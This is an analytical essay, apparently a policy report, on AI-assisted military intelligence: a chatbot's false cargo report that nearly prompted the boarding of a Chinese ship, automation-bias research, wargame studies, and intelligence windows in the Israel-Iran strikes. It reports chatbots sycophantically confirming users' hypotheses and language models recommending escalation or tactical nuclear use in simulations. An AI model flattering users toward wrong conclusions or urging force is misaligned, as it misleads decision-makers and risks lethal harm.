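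Everything known about the incident comes from four anonymous sources cited by CNN. According to CNN's wording, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces at length, all four said there was a plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described the boarding preparations. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

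According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, although a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the best current models would make the same mistake.

The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed or denied the story. An unnamed official declined to discuss specific intelligence or alleged operations and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). China's government had not commented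 by the next day. A Shanghai scholar told the state-run Global Times that AI creates risks when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026).

The phrase "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter by negotiation. Boarding the ship would have been more dangerous than the collision in one respect, because it would have been deliberate. If sailors had died, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that it had acted on a chatbot's mistake. Beijing would have had reason to doubt this, because a government that had wanted to seize the ship anyway would give the same explanation.

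### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in 1999, using students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an imperfect computer aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

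Soldiers have also trusted false machine-made reports in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

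Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes a cycle in which people trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it fails. Eventually they reach calibrated trust, relying on it about as much as its record justifies. If he is right, the ship incident belongs to the first stage. The second stage is also dangerous, since an officer who remembers the ship might ignore a correct warning of an attack because a chatbot helped write it.

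People can complete this cycle only if they find out when the technology was wrong. A Patriot crew learns within hours that it has shot down a friendly aircraft, but an analyst may never learn what was in a ship's hold. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a unit that has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects trust in it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

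This differs slightly from the cycle Horowitz describes, because the complete novices were distrustful. The study also compared people at one time and did not follow them as they learned. Still, it gives a reason to worry about the period just after an army gives chatbots to its whole staff, when many people know a little about them and few know much.

The participants were members of the public, and the AI gave them only a short identification. A chatbot can produce a page of plausible reasoning, and two studies from early 2026 suggest how this affects readers. In one, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people over three experiments. Many could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage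 points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their scores but did not remove the effect.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Most people who became more confident after a wrong answer cannot have known it was wrong, so Defense One (2026) seems to go too far in summarising the finding as people relying on AI even when they know it is wrong. Failing to notice an error is more worrying for an intelligence agency than knowingly accepting one, because an analyst with no doubts has no reason to ask a colleague to check.

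Taken at face value, those figures also show why agencies adopt such tools. A gain of 25 points when the chatbot is right outweighs a loss of 15 when it is wrong, provided it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. But this assumes that each extra wrong answer does only as much harm as each extra right answer does good. If it did ten times as much harm, the chatbot would have to be right about 86 percent of the time. An agency could therefore reasonably use a chatbot to summarise trade journals but forbid its use to identify cargo on a ship that the Navy might board.

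The other experiment, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, concerned sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with an AI system's help. A chatbot with no special instructions tended to give examples that fitted whatever rule the person had in mind. People became more confident but rarely found the true rule. When the examples were drawn at random from sequences that obeyed the true rule, people found it about five times as often.

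An analyst who already suspects a ship could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot whether its cargo might have a nuclear use, since many industrial goods might. The wording of the analyst's question about the Chinese ship is not public, so this is only one possible explanation of the error.

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts at work. Analysts have training, colleagues and a professional reputation to protect, which should make them more careful than volunteers solving puzzles. But they also have deadlines and far more material than they can read, which could make them less careful. A good test would be to plant errors in AI-drafted reports during an exercise and count how many the analysts and their supervisors catch.

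### When the machine recommends what to do

In the ship incident, a chatbot supplied false information and people decided how to respond. Officials could also ask a model how to respond. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than others, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

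Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences between the models are harder to dismiss. Two ministries could give the same facts to different companies' models and receive different advice about whether to use force, for reasons neither ministry knew or had chosen.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play teams of American advisers in a fictional crisis with China, then had older OpenAI models play the same game. The people and models agreed on much of the general approach but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

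The last two results matter more for intelligence than the aggression does. Real advisers are useful partly because they object, and such an objection stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. A model that simulates a polite consensus could make a leader think a plan has survived a debate.

In Payne's simulated crises of 2026, three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever surrendered or gave in to the other side's demands. GPT-5.2, one of the three models, was much more restrained in games without a deadline.

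These figures are alarming, but they describe models acting as leaders, not as advisers to people who could refuse. Nobody in the games would die, and a model may well treat a fictional crisis as a story or a contest. Different rules could also change the results considerably, since a game that offers many ways to escalate will probably produce more escalation. A game between two models also leaves out a government's lawyers, allies and parliament, and the officers who can resign.

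A model that always recommended force would affect a crisis only if officials were influenced by its advice. To measure that influence, researchers would have to give experienced officials the same simulated crisis, let only some of them consult a model, and compare their decisions. Without such evidence, the simulations are useful for choosing and testing models, but they are weak evidence of what governments will do.

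### The strike on a school in Minab

In late February 2026, an American missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: officers had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

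If that is accurate, people and software both relied on old data while the correction was stored elsewhere. AI did not invent the target the way the chatbot invented the nuclear cargo. Palantir, whose Maven system helped to select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Better software might even have prevented the strike by finding the analyst's note and connecting it to the building. But a list of targets on a screen can look current when its data are old, and automation bias makes people less likely to question it.

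The case closely resembles a disaster from before machine learning. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had chosen the building believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

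Official findings on Minab and the ship would help separate the software's errors from those of its users. In June, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID were about to begin a broad review of the war (Brest, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, 2026). In September, three Democratic senators asked that inspectors have unrestricted access to both cases (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). In October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on how President Trump uses AI to inform military operations (Wilkinson, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026).

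Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab by 26 November. No official findings on the ship appear to have come out by early December.

### People make these mistakes without AI

In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, and it spent about three weeks stranded at sea. China denied the charge and eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and said it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

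Analysts wrongly accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying weapons materials to the Middle East long before they had chatbots. The case also shows that inspecting a ship with its owner's consent is a safer way to act on a doubtful report than boarding it by force. Such an inspection can prove the intelligence wrong, although it gives a guilty crew more time to throw the evidence overboard.

People sometimes misjudge what a machine has recorded accurately. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew, under the stress of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. The people on the airliner might have lived if the ship's crew had trusted the computers more.

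A fair test of AI would compare it with human analysts, who sometimes fail badly. By that standard, AI may well make each report more accurate, but more serious errors could still reach commanders. Suppose a command's analysts write 1,000 reports a year, of which 2 percent contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors. Four bad reports reach commanders. Now suppose AI lets the same staff write 5,000 reports and halves the error rate to 1 percent, but the reviewers have less time for each report and catch only half the errors. Twenty-five bad reports reach commanders. To keep the number at four, the reviewers would have to catch 92 percent of the errors while reading five times as many reports.

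Reviewers could use a program to find the source of every factual claim in a draft and mark the claims that have none. If the intelligence about the Chinese ship never mentioned nuclear components, such a program would probably have flagged the report's central sentence before anyone read it. Reviewers should not give the program the first model's reasoning, which might lead it to make the same mistake. For a claim that could lead to the use of force, the program should also look for a different kind of evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo or a record from the port.

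Somebody in the military has to require these checks. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that there were no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets, according to The Maritime Executive. Schuler reports that organisations use different systems and safety procedures. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A month earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had published a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first".

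## Does faster intelligence give leaders more time or less?

Officials traced the false report about the Chinese ship to a chatbot only after aircraft had taken off. Leaders facing a large army usually have more time than that, and AI could give them even more by showing them sooner what the army is doing. But if both sides use all the time they save to act faster, leaders could end up with less.

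### Where the hours go

Suppose a rival starts preparing an attack at hour 0 and can launch it at hour 72. Satellites first detect the preparations at hour 24. Analysts need 20 hours to work out what is happening, so leaders get a report at hour 44. Leaders need 12 hours to disperse their own aircraft, so they must give the order by hour 60. That leaves them 16 hours to argue, consult allies and telephone the other government.

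Now suppose AI cuts the analysis from 20 hours to ten:

| Case | Report arrives | Leaders order dispersal | Time to deliberate | Rival can attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | Hour 44 | Hour 60 | 16 hours | Hour 72 |
| Leaders think for longer | Hour 34 | Hour 60 | 26 hours | Hour 72 |
| Leaders act sooner | Hour 34 | Hour 50 | 16 hours | Hour 72 |
| The rival speeds up too | Hour 34 | Hour 50 | 16 hours | Hour 62 |
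| Only the rival speeds up | Hour 44 | Hour 50 | 6 hours | Hour 62 |

Leaders who disperse their aircraft at hour 50 instead of hour 60 get them to safety sooner, but they decide without knowing what will happen in those ten hours. If the rival's troops start going home at hour 55, a government that had waited would not need to disperse its aircraft, and the rival would not have to decide how to respond.

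If the rival also saves ten hours, perhaps by using AI to plan its supplies and targets, the defender is back to 16 hours. The defender still needs its software, because without it only six hours would remain. Both sides are then stuck in a competition over speed that benefits neither.

Leaders also rarely know exactly when a rival will be ready. If they feared an attack as early as hour 60, they would have to give the order by hour 48. Even with the faster report, they would have only 14 hours, less than they had before AI. A reliable estimate of the rival's earliest possible attack may therefore help them more than faster processing would. That estimate depends mostly on fuel, bridges and trucks, which software can count well.

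Leaders could also gain time in other ways. Detecting the preparations at hour 14 would give them ten more hours, as would training squadrons to disperse in two hours instead of 12. If the aircraft were in shelters that could survive a first strike, leaders would not have to decide before the attack.

### The case that warning buys time

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays mainly about nuclear weapons, gives both sides of the argument. On the hopeful side, it points out that satellites give officials more time to understand a crisis, which relieves some of the pressure to decide quickly.

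Early warning has given leaders time before. Kennedy was able to deliberate in secret for about a week over the missiles in Cuba. In early November 2021, nearly four months before Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn the Kremlin. The warning did not stop the war, but lack of time was not the reason.

RSIS is more doubtful, because software speeds up detection much more than interpretation. A program can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to weigh explanations and coordinate with allies. Leaders also need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a rival is doing, so an early alarm can easily lead them to act sooner.

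Everyone then has to interpret the precaution too. Consulting allies may reassure them but convince the rival that a coalition is forming against it. If the rival responds by raising its own readiness, the defender's analysts may count this as further evidence of an attack. In the example, a government that orders dispersal at hour 50 could spend the next ten hours studying reactions to that order.

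Leaders are more likely to use the extra hours to think if they can take some precautions without the rival noticing. They also need to believe they can safely wait.

### When waiting looks dangerous

Governments fear waiting most when striking first brings a large advantage, because the side that hesitates may lose much of its ability to fight. The American campaign against Iran gave other governments reason to worry. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. By comparison, American planners listed about 150 separate targets for the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War, not counting army units and air-defence missile sites. Software explains only part of the difference, since precision weapons are now far more common.

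A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The actual time per target could have been much longer, because planners had presumably chosen many targets before the war.

The pace of these strikes shows how quickly a military can carry out a decision to fight, not how quickly its leaders must make one. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The pace affects later crises indirectly, because a state that expects to lose a thousand targets on the first day has more reason to disperse its forces early or to shoot first.

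In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes on Iran when he wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". The Jerusalem Post reported his remarks in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. His article suggests that Chinese officials see the speed of AI-assisted war as something to match, though it does not show that China's armed forces have changed their plans.

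If leaders do have to hurry, they will probably make worse decisions. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* summarises research showing that intense time pressure lowers the quality of decisions, partly because people fall back on mental shortcuts. In experiments with about 1,700 people, published in 2017, Michael Kirchler and colleagues found that hurried people took fewer risks when they stood to gain money and more when they stood to lose it. Leaders in a crisis often think mainly about what they might lose, so haste could make them more willing to take risks. But the volunteers were making decisions alone about money, whereas leaders have advisers and risk starting a war.

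Mental shortcuts can sometimes improve decisions. In 1988 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used computer simulations to compare ways of choosing between options. When time was very short, some simple rules did better than a thorough method that ran out of time halfway. A government could therefore agree on a few rules before a crisis, such as which precautions it will take on a first alarm and which it won't.

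### What Schneider's crisis games found

It is hard to test whether fear of waiting makes leaders attack, but Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run games relevant to the question. Her paper *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. Some players received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. The game materials warned that nobody knew how much damage the weapon would do or how long the damage would last.

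Players tended to ignore the warning and treat the weapon as a way out. Overestimating the weapon made them more likely to strike the enemy's nuclear forces first, and players who knew little about nuclear strategy were especially prone to this.

Schneider and two colleagues published results from 580 players in 2023. Players who learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable did not rush to use their weapons before losing them, which counts against the simplest version of the argument about waiting. But the vulnerability encouraged some to let subordinates launch without further permission or to automate the launch. Either would leave leaders less time to stop a mistake.

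The games varied what players could attack and what they had to protect, but did not compare long deadlines with short ones, so they are better evidence that overconfidence leads to attacks than that haste does. A good test of speed would give similar teams the same warning at different times and compare how many attacked.

### The railway timetables of 1914

People who worry about states competing on speed often point to the start of the First World War. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable", because each army had planned to mobilise by rail and feared that a rival would finish first. On 31 July 1914 General Joffre warned the French government that every day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of territory.

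Russia's army needed longer to assemble than France's, so Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could attack in strength. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day of talks left Germany less time to carry out this plan. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and declared war the next day, 1 August. The plan also depended on seizing the Belgian city of Liège and its railways within days, so mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion.

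This resembles the case in the table in which both sides speed up, but the comparison is poor in other ways. The deadlines in 1914 depended on trains, and better information would not have extended them much. Berlin confirmed Russia's general mobilisation within about a day of the tsar's order, so instant reporting would have saved less than a day.

Leaders also had more control than the phrase "war by timetable" suggests. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that statesmen knew mobilising would probably mean war and chose to do it anyway. Schneider similarly argues against blaming railways and telegraphs, since people built the arsenals and the Kaiser believed he could use them to win.

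Missiles can now destroy an airfield hundreds of kilometres away within minutes, which no country could do in 1914. Many modern forces can also raise and lower their readiness without calling up millions of reservists. A crisis involving missiles could therefore move faster today than in 1914, but governments may also find it easier to step back.

### Armies and cabinets are slower than software

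Governments moved slowly for most of the summer of 1914. Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia 25 days after the murder of its archduke, and faster analysis would not have shortened the delay. The government needed the agreement of Hungary's prime minister, many of its soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and it wanted to wait until France's president had finished a visit to Russia.

Later crises also had long pauses. Britain landed troops on the Falkland Islands seven weeks after Argentina invaded them in 1982, and mediators spent much of that time looking for a settlement. In 1990 and 1991 the United States and its allies took more than five months to assemble their forces before attacking Iraq. After gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir in April 2025, India waited 15 days before striking Pakistan.

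Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that speed would bring limited gains even to a military with AI that matched people at almost every task. Opponents adapt, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they answered drones with jamming and nets. An army also uses up its weapons, and can then fight only as fast as factories and transport replace them. He concludes that being first to field such AI would help a country less than many people expect, so the race to build it would be dangerous mainly if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it.

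Weisiger is discussing battles, and a government that doubts it can win a long war may still fear losing its air force in an afternoon. The slow build-up to many wars is also weak evidence of what happens once fighting starts. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and their leaders had to decide within hours how to answer each other's strikes. AI-enabled intelligence may therefore affect the pace of decisions more during a conflict than before it.

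Cyberattacks leave leaders the least time. In September 2026, a Chinese expert and an American expert warned that governments might have only minutes to decide whether a rival had ordered an attack by an AI system, according to The Jerusalem Post. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Saving ten hours of analysis would not help leaders if the exchange ended in ten minutes. They would have time to think only if the software had to wait for their decision before responding.

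### Rules that would protect time

A government could require a second, independent kind of evidence before using force in response to an AI-generated report. If this check took four hours in the example, the report would reach leaders at hour 38, leaving them 22 hours to deliberate, still six more than before AI. If the rival had also sped up, leaders would have only 12 hours. The rule would therefore be easier to follow if it allowed quiet, reversible precautions to begin during the check.

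American policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and NATO's AI strategy calls for systems whose results people can explain and trace, as RSIS notes. The American policy applies to weapons, not intelligence reports, and neither document requires a second source.

Other proposals would help rivals explain accidents to each other. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review incidents. If a drone came too close to a warship, both governments would already have rules for judging its behaviour and a way to ask about it.

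The United States and China had no such agreement in force in late 2026. Their militaries do have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and reviewed them in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Those talks could be a natural place to add rules for autonomous craft.

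The two countries have also been working on hotlines. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported.

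Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The dialogue and channel would not limit either country's AI, and neither side could verify or enforce them.

Progress since September has been slow. Military officials discussed additional crisis channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But disagreements inside the American administration were delaying the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine Profil's *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents*. Neither government appears to have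 announced a signing by early December.

In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet explained publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. China and the United States have had a military telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if someone answers, the caller may be lying, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim it was an accident. The claim would be more convincing if the caller stopped the operation at once and shared technical evidence.

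Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would rule out a war started by software alone, but it would not guarantee anyone time to think, because an officer can approve a recommendation in seconds. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, the Chinese expert who warned about cyberattacks, wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Their definition could require enough time to check the evidence.

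## Does an intelligence advantage tempt a state to strike first?

Leaders with plenty of time to think may still attack early if their intelligence about a rival will soon be out of date. In February 2026 Israel learned where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be on a particular Saturday morning. Israeli jets killed him there, and the war that began that day was still going on in late November. Accounts differ on how much this knowledge influenced the decision to fight.

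### Why secret knowledge is hard to save

A country can parade its tanks and threaten to use them without losing them, but revealing that it knows where a neighbour's commanders sleep would destroy the value of that knowledge, as with the secrets in Lindsey's model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that this need for secrecy makes it hard to deter a rival by showing off AI capabilities. Even if kept secret, the knowledge may become useless overnight if the neighbour catches a spy or a commander moves.

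In April 1943 American codebreakers read the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, a few days before he flew. American fighters shot down his aircraft, even though this could have alerted Japan that its codes were no longer safe. The Americans spread a story that coast watchers had spotted him.

A window of opportunity is a temporary advantage that a state expects to lose if it does not use it. Israel had one in September 2024, after hiding explosives in thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. American officials said at the time that Israel set off the explosives when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover them. The explosions killed 30 fighters and 12 civilians, according to Hezbollah figures cited by ProPublica.

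Suppose state A is negotiating with state B and will go to war if the talks fail. War is worth 0.65 to A while its spies can locate B's forces, and 0.5 if they cannot. Another month of talks has an even chance of producing a settlement worth 0.7. If A is sure to keep this intelligence for the month, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.675, so it keeps talking. If A has only an even chance of keeping it, waiting is worth about 0.64, which is less than the 0.65 from war now, so A attacks at once. A needs at least a two-thirds chance of keeping the intelligence to give the talks another month.

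Here the intelligence makes the war start sooner and removes the chance of a settlement, but A was already willing to fight without it. If instead there were no talks and the status quo were worth 0.6 to A, A would attack with the intelligence and stay at peace without it, so the intelligence would cause the war.

### Israel's attack of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. ProPublica reports that about 70 commandos, whom Israel had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries, opened fire on air defences and missile launchers that night. Israeli aircraft fired missiles at the bedrooms of nuclear scientists. Israeli hackers sent senior Iranian commanders a fake summons to a meeting in an underground bunker, which Israel then bombed, killing 20 people.

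An intelligence officer quoted in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) said Israel used AI to sift the data from which it chose targets. His job was to list Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. He spoke anonymously, and Israel also relied on spies, so outsiders cannot tell which targets it would have missed without AI.

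The order of events suggests that Israel collected much of this intelligence because it was preparing to attack. Its military began planning a bombing campaign in mid-2024, and the officer said the AI work started that October. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that Prime Minister Netanyahu ordered preparations for a strike after Israel had wrecked Iran's air defences and crippled its ally Hezbollah that autumn. Military intelligence set aside an office for about 120 people to work on targets, according to The Jerusalem Post. In December the staff still thought they were far from being able to cripple Iran before it could hit back.

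By March 2025 senior Israeli officials had decided to strike by June at the latest because, one person told Shih and colleagues, Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. This window of opportunity came mainly from damage to Iranian radars and missiles, which Iran knew about. The risk that Iran would find the smuggled weapons created a second deadline, which Israeli officials said partly influenced the date of the attack but not the decision to attack. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, says that political considerations involving the United States determined the date.

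Israel's main stated motive was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported that American agencies had concluded Iran was not actively pursuing one and was up to three years from being able to deliver one. Israeli officials also believed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, but they were more alarmed by his scientists' research. One official asked what would happen if Iran raced to build a weapon and Israel failed to notice.

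Israel had that fear because it could find a scientist's bedroom but was not confident of detecting a decision to build a bomb. This is close to the situation in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state attacks without proof because its rival might be arming in secret. The attack made part of this problem worse. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence's research department, said afterwards that Israel no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium or centrifuges were.

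Better intelligence made the attack much more effective, and Israel might have postponed it if the target lists had not been ready. But the evidence that intelligence gave Israel its reason to attack is weak.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

More is known about the role of AI in the second attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) reports that Israel hacked street cameras, payment systems and the hubs through which Iran had routed its internet traffic to be able to cut off its citizens' access. Israeli officials said that a new classified AI platform searched this material for clues to the leaders' movements. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli expert on Iran, said much of the data had been available before but impossible to process. The officials had some reason to make Iran feel watched, so they may have exaggerated. Klare's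 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites officials who said that, on the American side, Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons.

The timing is unusually well documented:

| Date in February | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | A second round of American–Iranian talks ends without significant progress |
| 21 | A planned date for the attack passes, partly because of bad weather |
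| 23 | Netanyahu tells President Trump that Khamenei and his advisers will meet on the 28th |
| 26 | Talks in Geneva fail, and by then the CIA has confirmed the meeting |
| 27 | Trump gives the final order |
| 28 | The attack begins |

Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reports that Trump was leaning towards an attack before the call of 23 February but had not decided when. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the operation had to happen anyway and was "a question of timing". Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Trump had already made up his mind. Banco, Slattery and Lubell's *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* reports that he had approved an operation in principle. Three people briefed on a later call between Trump and Netanyahu thought Netanyahu's arguments and the closing window were a catalyst for the final order.

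Even the effect on timing was probably smaller than this suggests. Sources told Axios that the original plan was to attack in late March or early April. But Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026) reports that planners were preparing to attack on 21 February, two days before Netanyahu's tip. The tip therefore cannot explain why the war came a month early, though it may explain why Trump chose 28 February after the earlier date passed.

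Accounts also differ on how rare the opportunity was. Liptak, Treene and colleagues write that Iran's senior leaders rarely gathered in the same place as Khamenei. But an Israeli security official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Inquirer, that Khamenei and his closest advisers had met "almost every week". Israel had considered striking the group before the war of June 2025 but had agreed with the United States to put the nuclear programme first. If the Post's report is right, Israel had this opportunity for months and did not start a war to take it.

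Officials nevertheless feared they would lose their chance if Khamenei moved to a bunker, and they wanted him to believe that no attack was imminent. An American official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) said that the attack had to hit Khamenei first to keep the element of surprise.

The United States could show Iran its ships and aircraft, and it explicitly threatened to use force if Iran rejected its final offer. But it could not tell Khamenei that it knew where he would be on Saturday, so this knowledge could not help the negotiators in Geneva. One Israeli official said those talks were meant to pass the time until the attack. Another said the talks were genuine and that real progress could have delayed the attack. Two American officials also denied that the talks were a ruse.

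In June 2025, Israel had also attacked days before a scheduled round of American–Iranian talks. Ynet's *Operation Narnia* calls that diplomacy a ruse as well. Whether or not the Geneva talks were a ruse, a government that has seen two such attacks has less reason to treat an invitation to talks as a sign that it is safe for now. Secret intelligence can thus make later crises harder to settle, because the state that has it needs its rival to feel safe.

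Trump had many other reasons to attack. Banco and colleagues mention Iran's missiles and nuclear programme, revenge for alleged plots to kill him, Iran's killing of protesters, and the success of the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran* (2026) also cites weeks of lobbying by Israel and Saudi Arabia. Netanyahu had pressed for a major assault for months and made his case in the White House Situation Room on 11 February, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). Trump also said he believed Iran was going to attack first, so he may have seen the American attack as pre-emptive.

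American agencies also gave the president bad news. The CIA expected a hardliner to replace Khamenei if he died, and intelligence officials predicted that Iran would strike American bases and Gulf allies. Both forecasts were correct. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* therefore argues that the war was a failure of presidential judgement, not of intelligence.

Accurate knowledge of targets may have made this judgement worse by making the war look easy. The United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in the first month, but O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they had still not won conclusively nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. An intelligence lead can tempt a state to strike first by making war look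 easy, even if the lead would never expire.

### What the weaker side can do

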